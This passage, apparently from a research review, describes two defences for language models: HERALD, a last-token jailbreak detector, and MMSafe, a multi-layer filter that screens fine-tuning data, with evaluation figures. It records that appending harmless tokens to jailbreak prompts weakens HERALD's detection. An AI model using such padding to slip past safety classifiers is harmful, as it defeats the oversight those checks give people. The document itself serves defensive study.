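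HERALD adds almost no computation, but it makes only one decision, at the end of the prompt, so it cannot respond if the answer later becomes unsafe. Because it relies on the last token, attackers can also weaken it by adding text to the end of a prompt. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered its F1 with Llama-3.1-8B from 86.3 to 81.5. Depending on the model, HERALD's false-alarm rate averaged 1.1% to 1.4% over seven kinds of harmless task, but was 2.9% to 6.1% on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

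Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, combine layers for a different purpose, filtering fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning a model on apparently harmless examples can weaken its refusals, so their filter, MMSafe, removes the riskiest examples beforehand. It makes one decision per training example and plays no part in generating text.

The layers were chosen by strengthening and weakening each one by 20% and measuring the change in the number of safe answers to harmful requests in 18 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 8 was important in many languages, while layers 12–14 stood out for Japanese and Korean and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. These differences are between inputs grouped by language, so they don't show whether the important layers vary from token to token.

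MMSafe reads one layer shared by all languages and two chosen for the example's language. At each layer, it measures how much closer the example is to the average unsafe answer than to the average safe one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 20% of examples with the lowest scores and compared the results with those of LARF, an earlier filter that reads one layer. The table gives the number of harmful responses after fine-tuning, as a percentage of the number after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples.

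| Model | LARF, one layer | MMSafe, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.9% | 41.1% |

MMSafe did better on three of the four models, clearly so on the two Qwen models, but adding layers did not help consistently. In tests on one of the two data pools, Qwen3-8B gave 4,721 harmful responses with LARF's single layer, and 4,891, 4,576 and 4,673 with two, three and four layers in MMSafe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 5,106 with LARF, and 4,810, 4,881 and 5,031 with MMSafe, so two layers worked best. These differences are only a few per cent, and some may come from chance variation between training runs, which Li and colleagues did not measure.
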